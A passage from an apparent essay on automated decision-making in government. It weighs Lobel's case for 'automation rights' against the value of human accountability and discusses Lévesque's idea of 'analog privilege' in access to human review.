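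Lobel wants legislators to compare software with humans on six points: how well they perform now, how many people they can serve, how explainable their decisions are, how traceable their failures are, how fast they can improve, and who is liable. She says people in this debate usually list the software's faults and ignore the human's. Where software does better, she proposes "automation rights", meaning a right to demand it and a duty to use it. In some cases the law would forbid humans to intervene.

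Her best example is aviation. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. Regulators accept that a pilot steering by hand would be more dangerous at that distance, and passengers don't complain.

Lobel is right that a requirement to involve a human needs a comparison to justify it. If its only purpose is accuracy, and the software is more accurate than the official who can overrule it, Vaccaro and colleagues' findings suggest that the requirement will often make decisions worse. But an autopilot differs from software that decides benefits claims. Everyone can agree whether the aircraft is at the right altitude, and the instruments show errors at once, while an agency may never learn that it refused a valid claim. The airline and its passengers also both want a safe flight, whereas an agency under pressure to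 save money may be content with a program that refuses too many people.

Her six comparisons also leave out whether anyone takes responsibility for the decision and answers to the person affected, which is central to the moral case for a human decision-maker. Someone who values this accountability could accept all her claims about performance and still object to a court without judges.

Much of what Lobel wants is compatible with human review. She supports using software to clear old criminal records so that people who qualify do not have to apply. Nobody needs a human to review their case before they receive something the law already entitles them to. An agency could let software approve claims by itself but require an official to examine the evidence before refusing one, much as California now does with medical care. This would cost less than reviewing every case, but it would not suit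 decisions such as hiring, where approving one applicant means rejecting others.

### Analog privilege

If human attention is expensive, institutions may reserve it for people with money or influence. In *Analog Privilege*, the legal scholar Lévesque uses the title phrase for the unearned ability to avoid AI systems and be treated individually by a human. Wealthy litigants hire lawyers while others make do with legal software. Social media companies apply crude automated moderation to ordinary users but have people review prominent users' posts. Well-connected job applicants bypass the screening software and get their résumés straight to a manager.

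Lévesque distinguishes systems that benefit the people in them from systems that harm them. Travellers, for example, have paid to join automated border schemes that let them skip the queue. With both kinds of system, the privileged have a choice that other people lack, so their privilege is not simply contact with humans. She also notes that the divide does not always follow class, since a well-paid lawyer may work under software that monitors her productivity.

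One of her examples shows the limits of a right to a human decision-maker. Some child welfare systems flag poor families because they use Medicaid-funded mental health services, while richer families who pay a private therapist for the same condition never enter the data, so the agency doesn't judge them at all. If the agency replaced its model with an official who read the same Medicaid records, that official would still look only at poor families. To fix this, the agency would have to stop treating the use of those services as a warning sign, or find a measure that covers everyone.

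Laws that promise a human may still leave poorer people with less human attention. An opt-out or a review on request helps people who know about it, understand the letter and have time to pursue the matter, and they are unlikely to be the poorest claimants. A ban on decisions made by software alone avoids this problem because everyone gets a human by default. But if the agency does not hire more staff, everyone may get an official who spends three minutes on each file, while people who can afford a lawyer still get someone's full attention.

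An agency could instead have an official review every refusal in which the claimant's records conflict or her earnings fall within, say, $500 of the threshold, plus a random sample of the rest to find errors that those criteria miss. The claimant who earned $4,800 would have her payslips checked without having to ask, whether or not she could afford a lawyer.
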